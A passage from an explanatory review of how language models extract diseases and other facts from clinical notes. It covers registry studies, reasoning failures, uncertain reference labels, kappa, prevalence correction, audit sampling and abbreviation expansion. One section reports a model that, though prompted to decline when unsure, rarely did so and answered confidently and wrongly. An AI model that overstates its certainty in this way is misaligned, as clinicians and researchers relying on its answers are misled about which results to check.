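Accuracy fell from each category to the next, but the last drop could be due to chance, because there were only four timing questions and their accuracies ranged from 20% to 88%. The choice of model is unlikely to explain the overall pattern, because the weaker model answered the simpler questions.

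Of the 4,214 answers, 87% matched the abstractors' exactly, 2% matched in part and 9% were wrong. In 1%, the model declined to answer.

Most questions about diseases were in the second category, but the model's accuracy on them varied by disease. The model was right about diabetes and hypertension for all 25 patients, about heart failure for 23, about high blood lipids for 19 and about a history of heart attack for 17, or 68%. With so few patients, the true accuracy on heart attack history could plausibly be from about 46% to 85%. The perfect score on hypertension is less impressive if most of these patients had hypertension, as most patients in the Alberta heart registry did.

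Matheson and colleagues attribute the difficulty with heart attacks to uncertain evidence, either a patient's own report of a heart attack that no doctor confirmed or Q waves of unknown age. Q waves are a pattern on the electrocardiogram that an old heart attack can leave. The study doesn't report how many of the 8 errors were false positives. It lists a "recall" of 100% for this question, but the figures show that this measure falls only when the model declines to answer, so it is not the share of heart attacks that the model found.

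### How often did the model admit uncertainty?

The model was prompted to decline when it was not confident, but it declined only 43 of 4,214 times. It never declined the question about heart attack history or the one about arrival time, and it got arrival time wrong for 20 of 25 patients.

Matheson and colleagues suggest that training is responsible. If a model earns credit for a correct answer and nothing for declining, guessing is always the better strategy.

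When asked whether bypass surgery was planned after discharge, the model abstained for 6 of 24 patients and answered correctly for 17 of the other 18. A registry could have sent those 6 patients to a human reviewer and accepted the remaining answers with little risk. For the question about heart attack history, the registry could not have known which 8 answers to check.

### Were the hard questions really answerable?

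A low score on an ambiguous question could mean the model failed or the question has no single right answer. Matheson and colleagues favour the first explanation. The two abstractors agreed on about 98% of answers before discussing them, so the researchers argue that even the hard questions have a right answer. In their view, the model failed to reconcile conflicting documents that a person usually could.

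The weakness in this argument is that 98% is an average over all the questions, most of which were easy. The researchers acknowledge this and did not record agreement for each category. Their figures still limit how much the abstractors could have disagreed about the hard questions.

The abstractors disagreed on 2% of the 4,214 answers, or about 84. The two hardest categories in the table contain 629 answers, and the model got 163 of them wrong or declined to answer. Even if all 84 disagreements were in those two categories, the abstractors would have agreed on about 87% of the answers, while the model was right on 74%. Disagreement between the abstractors could therefore account for at most about half of the model's failures in these categories.

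This supports the researchers' argument for the hard categories as a whole, but not for any single question. If the abstractors had disagreed about heart attack history for 8 of the 25 patients, the same number the model got wrong, overall agreement would have dropped by only 0.2 percentage points.

Agreement between abstractors also does not prove that the model failed to reconcile documents. Both abstractors had the same certification, and they may have shared conventions that are not in the registry's written definitions. The model may also have lacked some of the evidence, since for heart attack history it received clinical notes but not the separate laboratory and imaging reports.

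Two of the four researchers work for Carta Healthcare, which ran the study and supplied the abstractors, and the other two advise it. These ties are a reason to repeat the study independently, especially because the company's own staff produced the reference standard.

### Why can step-by-step reasoning make things worse?

Asking a model to reason step by step before it answers often improves its results in mathematics. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, tested whether it also helps with clinical text. They ran 95 models on 87 tasks in nine languages, including diagnosis, information extraction and summarisation. Each model did every task twice, once giving only the answer and once reasoning first.

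Reasoning lowered the average score for 82 of the 95 models. On a 100-point scale, GPT-4o fell from 44.2 to 40.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 44.8 to 43.3. Weaker models generally lost more. Thirteen models improved, but none by more than 2.2 points.

The first of Wu and colleagues' two main explanations is that errors accumulate over a long chain of reasoning. For example, if a model reads the invented note "Admitted w/ SBP, day 3 of ceftriaxone" and first concludes that the patient came in with a blood pressure problem, its later steps will build on that mistake. GPT-4o lost about 5% of its score on the tenth of cases with the shortest reasoning and about 15% on the tenth with the longest. Cases that need long reasoning are harder anyway, but the researchers compared both kinds of answer on the same cases, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the growing loss.

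The second explanation is that the reasoning departs from the note. Models' performance dropped less when their reasoning mentioned more of the medical concepts in the text. Reasoning that led to wrong answers also contained more numbers and abbreviations, such as "plt" for platelet count. In three difficult tasks, another model flagged unsupported claims in 7.7% of GPT-4o's chains of reasoning and 25.4% of Llama 3.3 70B's. A clinical expert who reviewed some of the reasoning found old illnesses treated as current.

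These are correlations, so they don't prove that length or drift caused the errors. The average also mixes accuracy, F1-scores and a measure of word overlap, and many of the tasks have little to do with detecting disease.

Step-by-step reasoning can still reduce a particular error. It lowered Llama 3.1 70B's average in this study by 4.0 points, but in tests by Sakib and colleagues it roughly halved the same model's false reports of drug use among drinkers. Considering drinking and drug use separately may have helped the model distinguish them. Researchers therefore need to test step-by-step reasoning on the disease in question.

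The amount of reasoning may matter less for newer models. In *CliniCARE-Bench*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.8 at low, medium and high reasoning effort on 148 cases from real records. The model produced 72% more text at high effort than at low effort, but its accuracy rose only from 71.6% to 72.3%.

### Which errors remain in recent models?

Unfamiliar vocabulary is a smaller problem than it was. Larger models usually interpret abbreviations better, and the newest ones also handle varied wording well. In *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis*, Xia (2026) rewrote 400 outpatient and emergency cases from a Shanghai hospital in six styles, including dialect, anxious speech and precise medical language, without changing the facts. The table shows how often three models named the right diagnosis from the Chinese versions.

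| Model | Worst style | Best style |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.9% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.5% | 98.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 96.7% | 97.8% |

Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, scored between 63% and 66%, so size made far more difference than style.

Xia also shows that a poor measure can count errors the models didn't make. When he checked the answers for expected keywords, the unusual styles appeared to reduce the information in them by about 7 percentage points. The models had often repeated the patient's own words instead of using the medical terms, and the keyword check counted this as lost information.

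These cases were much easier than hospital records. A typical case gave all the important facts in a little over 100 Chinese characters, and Xia included only patients with a definite diagnosis. The test had nothing like an old illness mentioned in one of 400 notes, or a suspected disease that a later scan ruled out.

Errors about time and thresholds have been more persistent, as GPT-5.2's mistakes with the multiple sclerosis notes suggest. *Documenting Trofinetide Treatment Phenotypes in Rett Syndrome with a Dual-LLM Consensus Pipeline* (2026) describes a system that tracks symptoms and side effects in patients with Rett syndrome, a rare genetic disorder of brain development. The system reports a finding only if two models agree. Of 29 errors the researchers examined, 48% were disagreements about how much evidence was enough, 41% put a finding in the wrong time period, and 10% concerned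 facts missing from the notes.

Models also leave out relevant facts when the record is long. Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026), in *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*, asked nine models 508 questions about patients at Stanford, whose records contained a median of 400 notes. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, including 78% of the facts in the reference answers, while GPT-5.4 included 72%. In a sample of answers, 99.2% of the statements were faithful to the record. As in the comparison of 46 models, recent models were better at avoiding false statements than at including every relevant fact. But the reference answers may list facts that not every clinician would include, and the researchers found that relying on a single reference answer makes models look worse than they are.

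### Answering when the record cannot settle the question

Chatrath and colleagues also tested whether recent models recognise when a record is inconclusive. They worked with clinicians to write 25 questions, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan, and asked each one about 30 patients from a Boston hospital. The models searched the records themselves and answered "yes", "no", "lack of data" or "medically ambiguous".

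The 16 systems chose the right answer in 65% to 76% of the 750 cases. The table shows five of the systems. "Unjustified answers" is the share of inconclusive cases in which the system answered yes or no, and "unnecessary abstentions" is the share of clear cases in which it gave neither answer.

| Model | Accuracy | Unjustified answers | Unnecessary abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66.4% | 52.7% | 12.2% |
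| GPT-5.4 | 71.1% | 36.7% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.1% | 38.7% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.2% | 31.3% | 12.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% | 32.0% | 10.5% |

GPT-5.4 gave fewer unjustified answers than its smaller version, but later GPT models did not improve steadily. GPT-5.5 may have had an advantage because it was one of three models whose votes produced most of the reference answers. The task was also hard for people. Two clinicians who independently reviewed the same 25 cases agreed on 80% of them.

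In one case, a patient with cirrhosis had fluid in the abdomen, but the record contained no test of the fluid. Spontaneous bacterial peritonitis (SBP), the infection from the earlier examples, could be neither confirmed nor excluded, so the right answer was "lack of data". Thirteen of the 16 systems answered yes or no, with a stated confidence of 78% to 100%. None of them needed help with the abbreviation, but seven treated the missing test as a negative result and ruled out the infection.

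Repeating the question would not reliably expose such errors. When the researchers ran five systems three times each on the 148 cases, each system gave the same wrong answer all three times in 14% to 21% of the cases.

### What has nobody tested yet?

Researchers have tested the models released in the second half of 2026 mostly on material that is easier to share than hospital notes. In *KlinikeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) had models question patients simulated by another language model, using 333 cases written by clinicians. Claude Opus 5.5 diagnosed 90.7% of the cases correctly, GPT-6 Astra 87.4% and GPT-4o 66.4%. *TeleMedBench* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 in online consultations based on published teaching cases.

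Models' diagnostic knowledge has clearly improved, but tests of that knowledge don't measure whether a model can tell a father's heart attack from the patient's in a long record. The closest evidence is from MedicalBench, where even Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol failed on many of the hard discharge summaries.

No published study appears to have given GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 complete clinical notes and asked whether each patient has a particular disease. Running these models on the same 380 notes with the same prompt would show whether recall has improved since 2024. The NIH notes would be the better test, because the Boston notes come from a public database and may be in the newer models' training data.

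## How are errors counted when the reference labels are uncertain too?

A model's answer counts as an error when it differs from the reference standard, but that standard can be wrong. The people who label clinical notes have to interpret the same shorthand, vague wording and borderline cases as the model. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Guidance of development, validation, and evaluation of algorithms for populating health status*, warn that a true gold standard is rarely available and that an imperfect one can bias estimates of accuracy.

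### Where the labels come from

| Source of the labels | How ambiguity causes errors |
|---|---|
| One reviewer | One person's reading of an unclear line becomes the right answer |
| Two reviewers and an adjudicator | The adjudicator may have to choose between two defensible readings, and never sees the errors that both reviewers made |
| A registry | Staff apply rules that the notes don't mention, and may use information from outside the notes |
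| Diagnosis codes | Coders interpret the same unclear notes, and some codes stand for diseases that doctors only suspected |

Most evidence on how often single reviewers make errors comes from people extracting data from research articles. *Core open science practices in major medical journals* reports that their error rates typically range from 15% to over 40%, and adding a second reviewer reduces the errors but doesn't eliminate them. Rates for medical charts may differ, but the cause is probably similar. When the paper's researchers audited their own labels for whether articles shared data, they corrected about a third, and many of the corrections reflected different views of the definition rather than oversights.

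Specialists also disagree. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records*, Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2026) had two oncologists independently answer each of 500 questions about patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The two agreed on 65.2% of the questions. The researchers kept another 28.6% after a senior haematologist reviewed the disagreement. They excluded the other 6.2%, which probably made the test easier.

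An AI system's answers then differed from the reference standard on 115 of the remaining 469 questions. The haematologist judged that both answers were defensible in 39 of these cases and that the reference standard was wrong in 11. Not counting those 50 as errors lowers the system's error rate from 25% to 14%. The system made clear errors about as often (12.2%) as the oncologists disagreed (13.6%), but 58% of its errors were clinically significant, compared with 19% of the oncologists' disagreements.

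Some teams agree on labels by discussion and keep no record of each reviewer's first answer, so nobody can calculate how often the reviewers disagreed. The reviewers in *Documenting Trofinetide Treatment Phenotypes in Rett Syndrome with a Dual-LLM Consensus Pipeline* worked this way, and they had no written guideline. The researchers think this partly explains why so many of the system's apparent errors were disagreements about the threshold for a positive label, and they recommend a written guideline that states how severe a symptom must be to count.

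### Two readers and 100 multiple sclerosis notes

*Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model* gives enough detail to show how uncertain labels affect a model's score. The researchers used 100 notes from a Chicago hospital on patients with multiple sclerosis, a disease in which the immune system damages the nerves. A pre-medical student and a senior neurologist each recorded which of 17 features, such as weakness, falls and tremor, were present in each note. They worked from written definitions and had practised together on sample notes.

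The two gave the same answer for 1,535 of the 1,700 labels, or 90.3%. But most features were absent from most notes, so much of this agreement was easy to reach. Cohen's kappa adjusts for that:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two readers would agree if each gave as many positive labels as they actually did, but to notes chosen at random. If *a* and *b* are the shares of notes that the two readers mark as positive, chance agreement equals *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). The table compares weakness, a common feature, with hyperreflexia (overactive reflexes), a rare one. The chance agreement and the number of notes that both readers marked as positive were calculated from the study's other figures.

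| | Weakness | Hyperreflexia |
|---|---|---|
| Notes marked by the student | 40 | 1 |
| Notes marked by the neurologist | 41 | 5 |
| Notes marked by both | 30 | 0 |
| Observed agreement | 79% | 94% |
| Chance agreement | 51.8% | 94.1% |
| Kappa | 0.56 | −0.02 |

The readers agreed more often about hyperreflexia, but only because both left nearly every note unmarked. When a feature is rare, the agreement expected by chance is close to 100%, and a few disagreements can reduce kappa to zero. Researchers should therefore report the number of positive labels along with kappa.

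A low kappa also doesn't show whether the notes were ambiguous or one reader made mistakes. For hyperreflexia, GPT-5.2 marked all five notes that the neurologist had marked and one other, for a kappa of 0.90 with the neurologist. Probably the notes were clear enough to an expert and the student had missed the signs.

Across all 17 features, both readers marked 178 labels as present, and only one reader marked another 165. They agreed on 52% of the labels that at least one of them had marked. The neurologist reviewed the 165 disputes, keeping the original neurologist's label in 93 and adopting the student's in 72. The final label was "present" in 106 of the disputes, which suggests that the readers overlooked features more often than they marked absent ones as present.

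### Were GPT-5.2's false positives really false?

GPT-5.2 received the same definitions and had to quote evidence for every feature it reported. It had 22 false negatives and 83 false positives when judged against the final labels. After rereading the notes, the researchers sorted the 83 false positives as follows.

| Finding on review | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Probably correct | 45 | "Spastic paraparesis" as weakness and spasticity |
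| Denied or resolved | 16 | "No ataxia" as ataxia (poor coordination) |
| Weak evidence | 12 | "On waiting list for therapist" as a psychiatric symptom |
| In the past | 6 | "Depression in past" as a current symptom |
| Inferred from a drug | 4 | "Baclofen prescribed" as spasticity |

The researchers did not recalculate the model's precision after this review, but their tables contain the necessary numbers. GPT-5.2 marked 345 labels as present:

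Precision with the original labels = (345 − 83) / 345 = 262/345 ≈ 76%

Precision if the 45 are correct = (262 + 45) / 345 = 307/345 ≈ 89%

More than half of the apparent false positives may have been errors in the reference standard. If so, the two readers missed at least 45 of 329 features, or about 14%, even after adjudication.

The 89% is less certain than the 76% because the researchers could see the model's quotation when they judged each answer. A plausible quotation may persuade a reader who would have decided otherwise from the note alone. The neurologist's dual role is another weakness because people may favour their own earlier answers, although the neurologist sided with the student in 72 disputes.

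The researchers did not review the 22 false negatives, because the model gives no quotation when it reports that a feature is absent. Some of these false negatives may also have been errors in the reference standard, in which case the model's recall was higher than the measured 92%.

They also didn't recheck the 1,333 labels that the model and the reference standard both gave as absent. If 2% of these features were present, the model missed another 27, and its recall would be 307/356, or about 86%, even with the 45 counted as correct. Rechecking only the disagreements can't reveal such errors. It can only raise the model's score, because it can turn an error into a correct answer but never the reverse.

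This matters less if people and models make different mistakes. *Who Fails Where?* (2026) found that they did in 49 ultrasound reports on endometriosis, a disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere. But a reader and a model may well both misread an abbreviation when its usual meaning is wrong in that note. Several models can also share an error. For example, all the models with publicly known training text failed on the same 18 MedLingo terms.

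Comparing the human labels with the answers of several models identifies only some of the labeling errors. In *Beyond human gold standards*, a study of research abstracts, a fourth reviewer reconsidered the human label whenever more than four models agreed on a different answer. This focuses the review on labels that are likely to be wrong, but it misses any error that the models share with the human labelers.

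### Errors in routine hospital data

Registry data can save researchers the work of labelling notes, but staff often enter the data under time pressure. In *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, Nachbar, Yi and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3.1 8B to fill in registry forms from German notes on prostate cancer patients. The forms had 61 items per patient. For the 10 patients in the test set, a medical physicist checked the existing values against the notes and found that about 7.5% needed correction.

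Most of the corrections involved the date of diagnosis or the date of the first ECOG score, a rating of how well a cancer patient manages daily activities. A note may give several dates for a diagnosis, or only a month and year. The model failed to match the corrected values for 16.2% of the items, so a 7.5% error rate in the reference standard could have distorted its score considerably. The 7.5% is a rough estimate because it comes from only 10 patients at one hospital.

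When the reference standard is wrong, the model can also be wrong. The researchers developed the prompts using notes from 90 patients. For 24 of them, the model reported a first ECOG date but the registry had none. The notes contained a date for 23 of these 24 patients, but the model gave the correct date for only 14.

Researchers also cannot assume that, when a model and human staff disagree, the same side is usually right. *Large Language Models for Accurate Medical Chart Abstraction* (Zhong, Porto and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama 3.3 70B with trained hospital staff on 2,416 reports of procedures to remove clots from brain arteries. For each of eight items, two stroke physicians and four medical students reviewed 20 reports on which the model and the staff disagreed.

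The model was right in all 20 cases about whether the patient had received a clot-dissolving drug. On whether doctors had widened an artery in the brain with a balloon, the staff were right in 19 cases and the model in 1. Doctors described this procedure in many ways, such as "balloon remodeling" or just the name of the device. Replacing the staff's labels with the model's for this item would have made the reference standard worse.

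The staff also based some of their labels on tables with details missing from the reports, so the model's apparent misses may include facts that were not in its input.

### Correcting a count of patients

A researcher who only wants to know how common a disease is doesn't have to find every wrong answer. If the model's sensitivity and specificity are known, a formula can correct the total. The share of patients whom the model reports as having the disease is the apparent prevalence, and it includes both true and false positives:

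apparent prevalence = sensitivity × true prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true prevalence)

Solving for the true prevalence gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true prevalence = (apparent prevalence + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the heart registry that Pan and colleagues studied, 27.7% of patients had diabetes. The model's sensitivity was 0.910 and its specificity 0.855, so it would report:

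0.910 × 0.277 + 0.145 × 0.723 = 0.357, or 35.7%

The correction recovers the true figure:

(0.357 + 0.855 − 1) / (0.910 + 0.855 − 1) = 0.212/0.765 = 0.277, or 27.7%

The correction works perfectly here because the error rates came from the same patients. "True" means only "according to the reference standard". If the registry left out some patients with diabetes, as Pan and colleagues' review of false positives suggests, the corrected figure leaves them out too. It also leaves out patients whom nobody diagnosed.

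The correction is less reliable when the model is poor at separating patients with and without the disease, because the denominator is then small and dividing by it magnifies any error in the numerator. For diabetes, the denominator is 0.765, so an error of 1 percentage point in the apparent prevalence becomes 1.3 points. For hypertension, with a sensitivity of 0.943 and a specificity of 0.326, the denominator is 0.269 and the same error becomes 3.7 points.

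Prevalence is even harder to estimate for rare diseases. Suppose 0.1% of patients have a disease and a model has a sensitivity of 90%. If the researcher believes the specificity is 99.0% when it is really 98.9%, the corrected prevalence is 0.21%, about twice the truth. If the specificity is really 99.2%, the corrected prevalence is negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to count overlapping comments in reviews of scientific papers and set negative results to zero, which avoids an impossible answer but doesn't provide a useful estimate.

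*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) describes a way around this problem that was used to find pregnant women in police reports of car crashes. The researchers first selected the reports most likely to mention a pregnancy and applied the correction only to those, where true cases were far more common. They then separately estimated how many cases the first step had missed and added that number to the total. A hospital could do the same for a rare disease by starting with patients who had been given a relevant test or drug.

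### The same correction at another hospital

The correction can fail if a researcher measures error rates at one hospital and uses them at another. In the table, hospitals B and C are invented, and all three hospitals have the same share of patients with diabetes. At B, the model misreads some local shorthand as meaning diabetes. At C, it doesn't recognise the usual local abbreviation for diabetes but produces fewer false positives.

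| | Alberta registry | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True prevalence | 27.7% | 27.7% | 27.7% |
| Sensitivity | 91.0% | 91.0% | 70.0% |
| Specificity | 85.5% | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| Apparent prevalence | 35.7% | 39.7% | 26.6% |
| Corrected with Alberta's error rates | 27.7% | 32.9% | 15.8% |

At hospital B, the correction improves the estimate, but the result is still about 33%, or 52 patients too many in every 1,000. At hospital C, it makes the estimate much worse, because the missed cases and false positives had almost cancelled out in the uncorrected figure. A researcher who compared the corrected figures would conclude that diabetes was twice as common at B as at C.

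*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports the same kind of failure when language models grade other models' answers. In simulations, correcting two models' scores with error rates measured on only one of them could give a worse comparison than no correction. In a test with biology questions, this correction reversed which of two models appeared more accurate.

Real differences between hospitals can be large. *GS-BrainText* (2026) reports that a program that reads brain scan reports varied in performance by up to 12 points between Scottish sites. That program uses hand-written rules, so a language model might vary less. But *Temporal and cross-site validation of an AI system for self-harm detection* warns that differences in vocabulary alone can severely affect programs that read clinical text.

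Each hospital therefore needs to measure sensitivity and specificity on its own notes, with the case definition, prompt and filter it will use in practice. Precision alone is not enough, because it does not account for missed cases. The hospital should also measure how often its reviewers agree, since their reading of local shorthand determines the labels. A new model, prompt or note template can change the error rates, so any of these is a reason to repeat the measurements.

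The sample also has to be large enough. If the Alberta specificity of 85.5% came from 100 patients without diabetes, the true value could plausibly be between about 79% and 92%, and the corrected prevalence would range from about 21% to 34%. With 1,000 such patients, the corrected prevalence would range from about 26% to 30%.

### Which notes should an audit include?

In the simplest audit, reviewers read the charts of randomly chosen patients. This gives unbiased estimates, but if the disease is rare, most of the charts will be negative. At a prevalence of 2%, a sample of 500 patients would include about 10 cases, too few to measure sensitivity well.

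Many researchers instead review equal numbers of patients the model labeled positive and negative. *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* (Bhasin, Bielinski and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can mislead. In its example, a program labels 100 patients positive and 1,000 negative, and reviewers check 50 from each group. They find disease in 49 of the positives and 3 of the negatives, which appears to give a sensitivity of 49/52, or 94%.

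But each reviewed positive represents 2 patients, and each reviewed negative represents 20. The 49 true positives represent 98 patients and the 3 missed cases represent 60, so the sensitivity is 98/158, or 62%. This mistake may be common. In an earlier survey, Wang and colleagues found that more than half of validation studies may give biased estimates of sensitivity and specificity.

Even the 62% is uncertain, because it depends on only three missed cases. The sample of 50 negatives is compatible with about 21 to 162 missed patients among the 1,000, or a sensitivity between 38% and 82%. Bhasin and colleagues give a range of 55% to 68%, which seems too narrow for so few cases. An audit usually needs many more negatives than positives to estimate sensitivity well.

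Reviewers can use their time better by dividing the patients the model called negative into groups and reading more records from the groups where missed cases are likely. In this invented audit of 10,000 patients for diabetes, one group is the patients whose records mention insulin, metformin or a high blood sugar.

| Group | Patients | Reviewed | Cases found | Estimated cases in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
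| Model says yes | 500 | 100 | 80 | 400 |
| Model says no, but the record contains a clue | 1,500 | 150 | 8 | 80 |
| Model says no, and there is no clue | 8,000 | 200 | 1 | 40 |

The estimated sensitivity is 400/520, or about 77%. Without the last group, the estimate would be 400/480, or 83%, because it would leave out patients whose diabetes appears only in wording that nobody thought to search for. The single case found in that group represents 40 patients, so a careful researcher would review more of the group's records before relying on the result.

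If a model gives a probability with each answer, researchers can also review more of the answers with probabilities near the middle of the scale. *Counting the Uncounted* did this and included random cases from both ends. The random cases matter because models can be confident and wrong.

Reviewers should read the full chart, not just the text that reached the model, or they will miss the cases that a filter removed. They should also decide on a label before they see the model's answer. The experts who approved Wang and colleagues' guidance dropped a recommendation to blind reviewers because they considered it unimportant. Blinding is probably more important when reviewers are checking a language model, because the model can give a persuasive reason for a wrong answer.

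### Reporting results by type of ambiguity

An overall accuracy score depends on the share of difficult notes in the test. Suppose a model is right about 95% of clear mentions of a disease and 60% of ambiguous ones. It will score 91.5% at a hospital where 10% of mentions are ambiguous and 81% at one where 40% are, although its accuracy on each type is the same at both hospitals. Separate scores for abbreviations, unusual wording, suspected or past diseases, and atypical cases would let the second hospital predict the drop.

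Researchers should assign the types before they see the model's answers, as Matheson and colleagues did with their six categories of registry question. Otherwise they may be tempted to call a note ambiguous because the model got it wrong. They should also report human agreement for each type, not just an average such as the 98% in that study.

Some notes have no single right answer, and forcing reviewers to choose one hides the ambiguity. In *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026), clinicians who checked information extracted from discharge summaries could label an item "ambiguous", separately from any kind of error. Researchers can then calculate a score twice, counting every ambiguous item as wrong the first time and as right the second. If reviewers judge 70 of a model's 100 positive answers correct, 10 wrong and 20 ambiguous, its precision is between 70% and 90%. A better model could correct the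 10 wrong answers, but to resolve the 20 ambiguous ones the hospital needs a clearer case definition or more information about the patients.

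## What reduces the errors, and at what cost?

A hospital can change a note before the model reads it, change how the model reads it, or check the answers afterwards. Every remedy takes time or money, and most can also introduce new errors.

### Fewer abbreviations at the source

Only the person who writes an abbreviation knows for certain what it means, so the best time to remove the ambiguity is while the clinician is typing. Some hospitals have tried alerts that flag unapproved abbreviations. According to *Efficient Standardization of Clinical Notes using Large Language Models* (Hier, Carrithers and colleagues, 2025), clinicians did not accept these alerts well, and there is no evidence that the alerts changed how doctors write. The Sydney study of discharge letters had better results with software that prompted doctors to expand their abbreviations. Neither approach helps with notes already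 in the record.

### Expanding abbreviations afterwards

A program can also expand the abbreviations in finished notes. Hier and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite 1,618 notes from a neurology clinic, and it expanded an average of 15.8 abbreviations per note. They estimate that each note took about 20 seconds and cost 1 to 10 cents. At that price, rewriting the 551,095 notes in the Alberta study would cost about $5,500 to $55,000. The researchers compared 20 of the rewritten notes with the originals in detail and found no lost content, but they did not test whether a model detects diseases better in the rewritten notes.

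Their prompt gave "MS" as an example of an abbreviation to resolve from context, with "multiple sclerosis" as the answer. That will usually be right in a clinic for multiple sclerosis and similar diseases. On a surgical ward, where "MS" may mean morphine sulfate, the same example could lead the model to mistake a painkiller for a disease.

A wrong expansion does more damage than an unexpanded abbreviation because it hides the ambiguity from every later step. Suppose a program rewrites "Admitted w/ SBP, day 3 of ceftriaxone" as "Admitted with systolic blood pressure, day 3 of ceftriaxone". A good model could have used the antibiotic in the original line to identify spontaneous bacterial peritonitis. The rewritten line gives no sign that "SBP" was ever there, so a second model would probably repeat the error, as would a human reviewer who saw only the new text. Keeping the abbreviation in brackets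 after the expansion, as Hier and colleagues did for common abbreviations, lets later readers see that it could have another meaning.

Rewriting can also turn a suspicion into a diagnosis. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026), a study of how model-written notes affect the models that later read them, counts this as contradicting the clinician's summary.

### A heart failure pipeline in Germany

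*End-to-end pipeline for automated heart failure diagnosis* (Tang, Verket and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first expands the abbreviations in German notes, then translates the notes into English, links the medical terms to SNOMED CT (a standard vocabulary of clinical terms), and predicts whether the patient has heart failure and which type.

The system compares the words around an abbreviation with sample sentences for each possible meaning, and expands the abbreviation only if the similarity reaches a threshold. With a low threshold of 0.1, it correctly expanded 96.1% of the abbreviations in CASI, the public collection of snippets from American notes. On a harder English test with more than 380 different abbreviations, it was right for 64.5%, partly because the researchers had no sample sentences for 59 of the abbreviations. The next table, calculated from their results, shows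 what happened on the harder test as the threshold rose.

| Threshold | Expanded correctly | Expanded wrongly | Left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 64.5% | 34.2% | 1.3% |
| 0.4 | 52.4% | 22.8% | 24.8% |
| 0.5 | 29.5% | 9.3% | 61.2% |
| 0.6 | 10.0% | 1.7% | 88.3% |

The lowest threshold gives the most correct expansions but gets about a third of the abbreviations wrong. If a capable language model will read the note next, a threshold of 0.5 may be better, since the model can still interpret an abbreviation that the program left unexpanded.

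Expanding abbreviations raised the F1-score for linking terms to the vocabulary from 76.6% to 78.8% on hospital notes. The score barely changed on research abstracts, which usually spell out their abbreviations.

The researchers tested the last step on 846 German patients. The F1-score was 57.1% with coded data alone, 63.7% with the SNOMED CT terms alone and 65.3% with both. A German language model that read the notes directly, combined with the same coded data, also scored 65.3%. Expanding, translating and linking therefore scored no higher than reading the notes directly, though a doctor can inspect a list of standard terms more easily than the inner workings of a language model. The system did worst on patients whose hearts pump slightly less blood than normal, a group that doctors define by a range on a numerical scale. It classified 25.2% of them correctly, compared with 86.0% of patients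 without heart failure.

### Expanded notes as training material

Le, Haddadan and Thieu (2025), in *ACE-ICD*, used expanded abbreviations to supplement the original text rather than replace it, so wrong expansions do less harm. They trained a program to assign diagnosis and procedure codes to discharge summaries, using both the doctor's original version of each summary and a version in which Llama 3.1 70B had expanded the abbreviations. The program learned to give both versions the same codes.

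On 50 common codes, the F1-score rose from 73.5% to 75.0%. On 50 rare codes, ACE-ICD scored 48.1%, compared with 31.4% for an earlier program of the same design. Expansion produced only part of these gains, because training the program to give consistent answers helped even without it.

The benefit depended on the quality of the expansions. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters expanded only 18.8% of abbreviations correctly, and training on its output made the coding worse than using no expansions. The 70-billion-parameter model expanded 60.8% correctly and improved the coding most, but it still expanded "pms" (premenstrual syndrome) as "previous medical symptoms". Le and colleagues suspect that many wrong expansions do little harm because the terms are irrelevant to the codes.

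### Worked examples and vocabulary lookup

Worked examples in the prompt can show a model how to apply a rule that is hard to put into words. *Retrieval augmented generation based dynamic prompting for few-shot biomedical named entity recognition* (2025) describes a system for marking medical terms that picks, for each new text, the labelled examples most similar to it. On notes from a Boston hospital, GPT-4's F1-score rose from 73.9% with 10 examples to 75.1% with 20, while Llama 3's fell from 71.6% to 65.4%. A hospital therefore has to test how many examples work best with its own model.

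Looking up terms in a clinical vocabulary helps with varied wording. SNOMED CT, for example, arranges its terms in a hierarchy that shows when one disease is a type of another. But choosing the right entry can be difficult. *A simplified retriever to improve accuracy of phenotype normalizations* compared two ways to match doctors' phrases to terms in the Human Phenotype Ontology. Always choosing the term with the highest similarity score matched "absent ankle jerks" to "absent knee jerk reflex", and "pale fundi" (a finding at the back of the eye) to "pale eyelashes". GPT-3.5, given retrieved candidate terms, chose "absent ankle reflexes" and "depigmented fundus", whose similarity scores were only 0.01 lower. Neither method can determine whether a finding belongs to the patient or to a relative, because a vocabulary contains no information about the person in the note.

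### Training on local notes

The Japanese primary care study shows what a hospital can gain by training a model on its own notes. Yoshihara and colleagues used a single graphics card to train two sizes of Gemma 2 on 500 notes. The table compares F1-scores for the trained models, the same models given worked examples, and hand-written rules.

| Method | All items | Tiredness and muscle pain | Date of onset |
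|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 0.685 | 0.926 | 0.168 |
| Gemma 2 2B with examples | 0.613 | 0.744 | 0.827 |
| Gemma 2 2B, trained | 0.822 | 0.824 | 0.887 |
| Gemma 2 27B with examples | 0.863 | 0.863 | 0.923 |
| Gemma 2 27B, trained | 0.906 | 0.926 | 0.957 |

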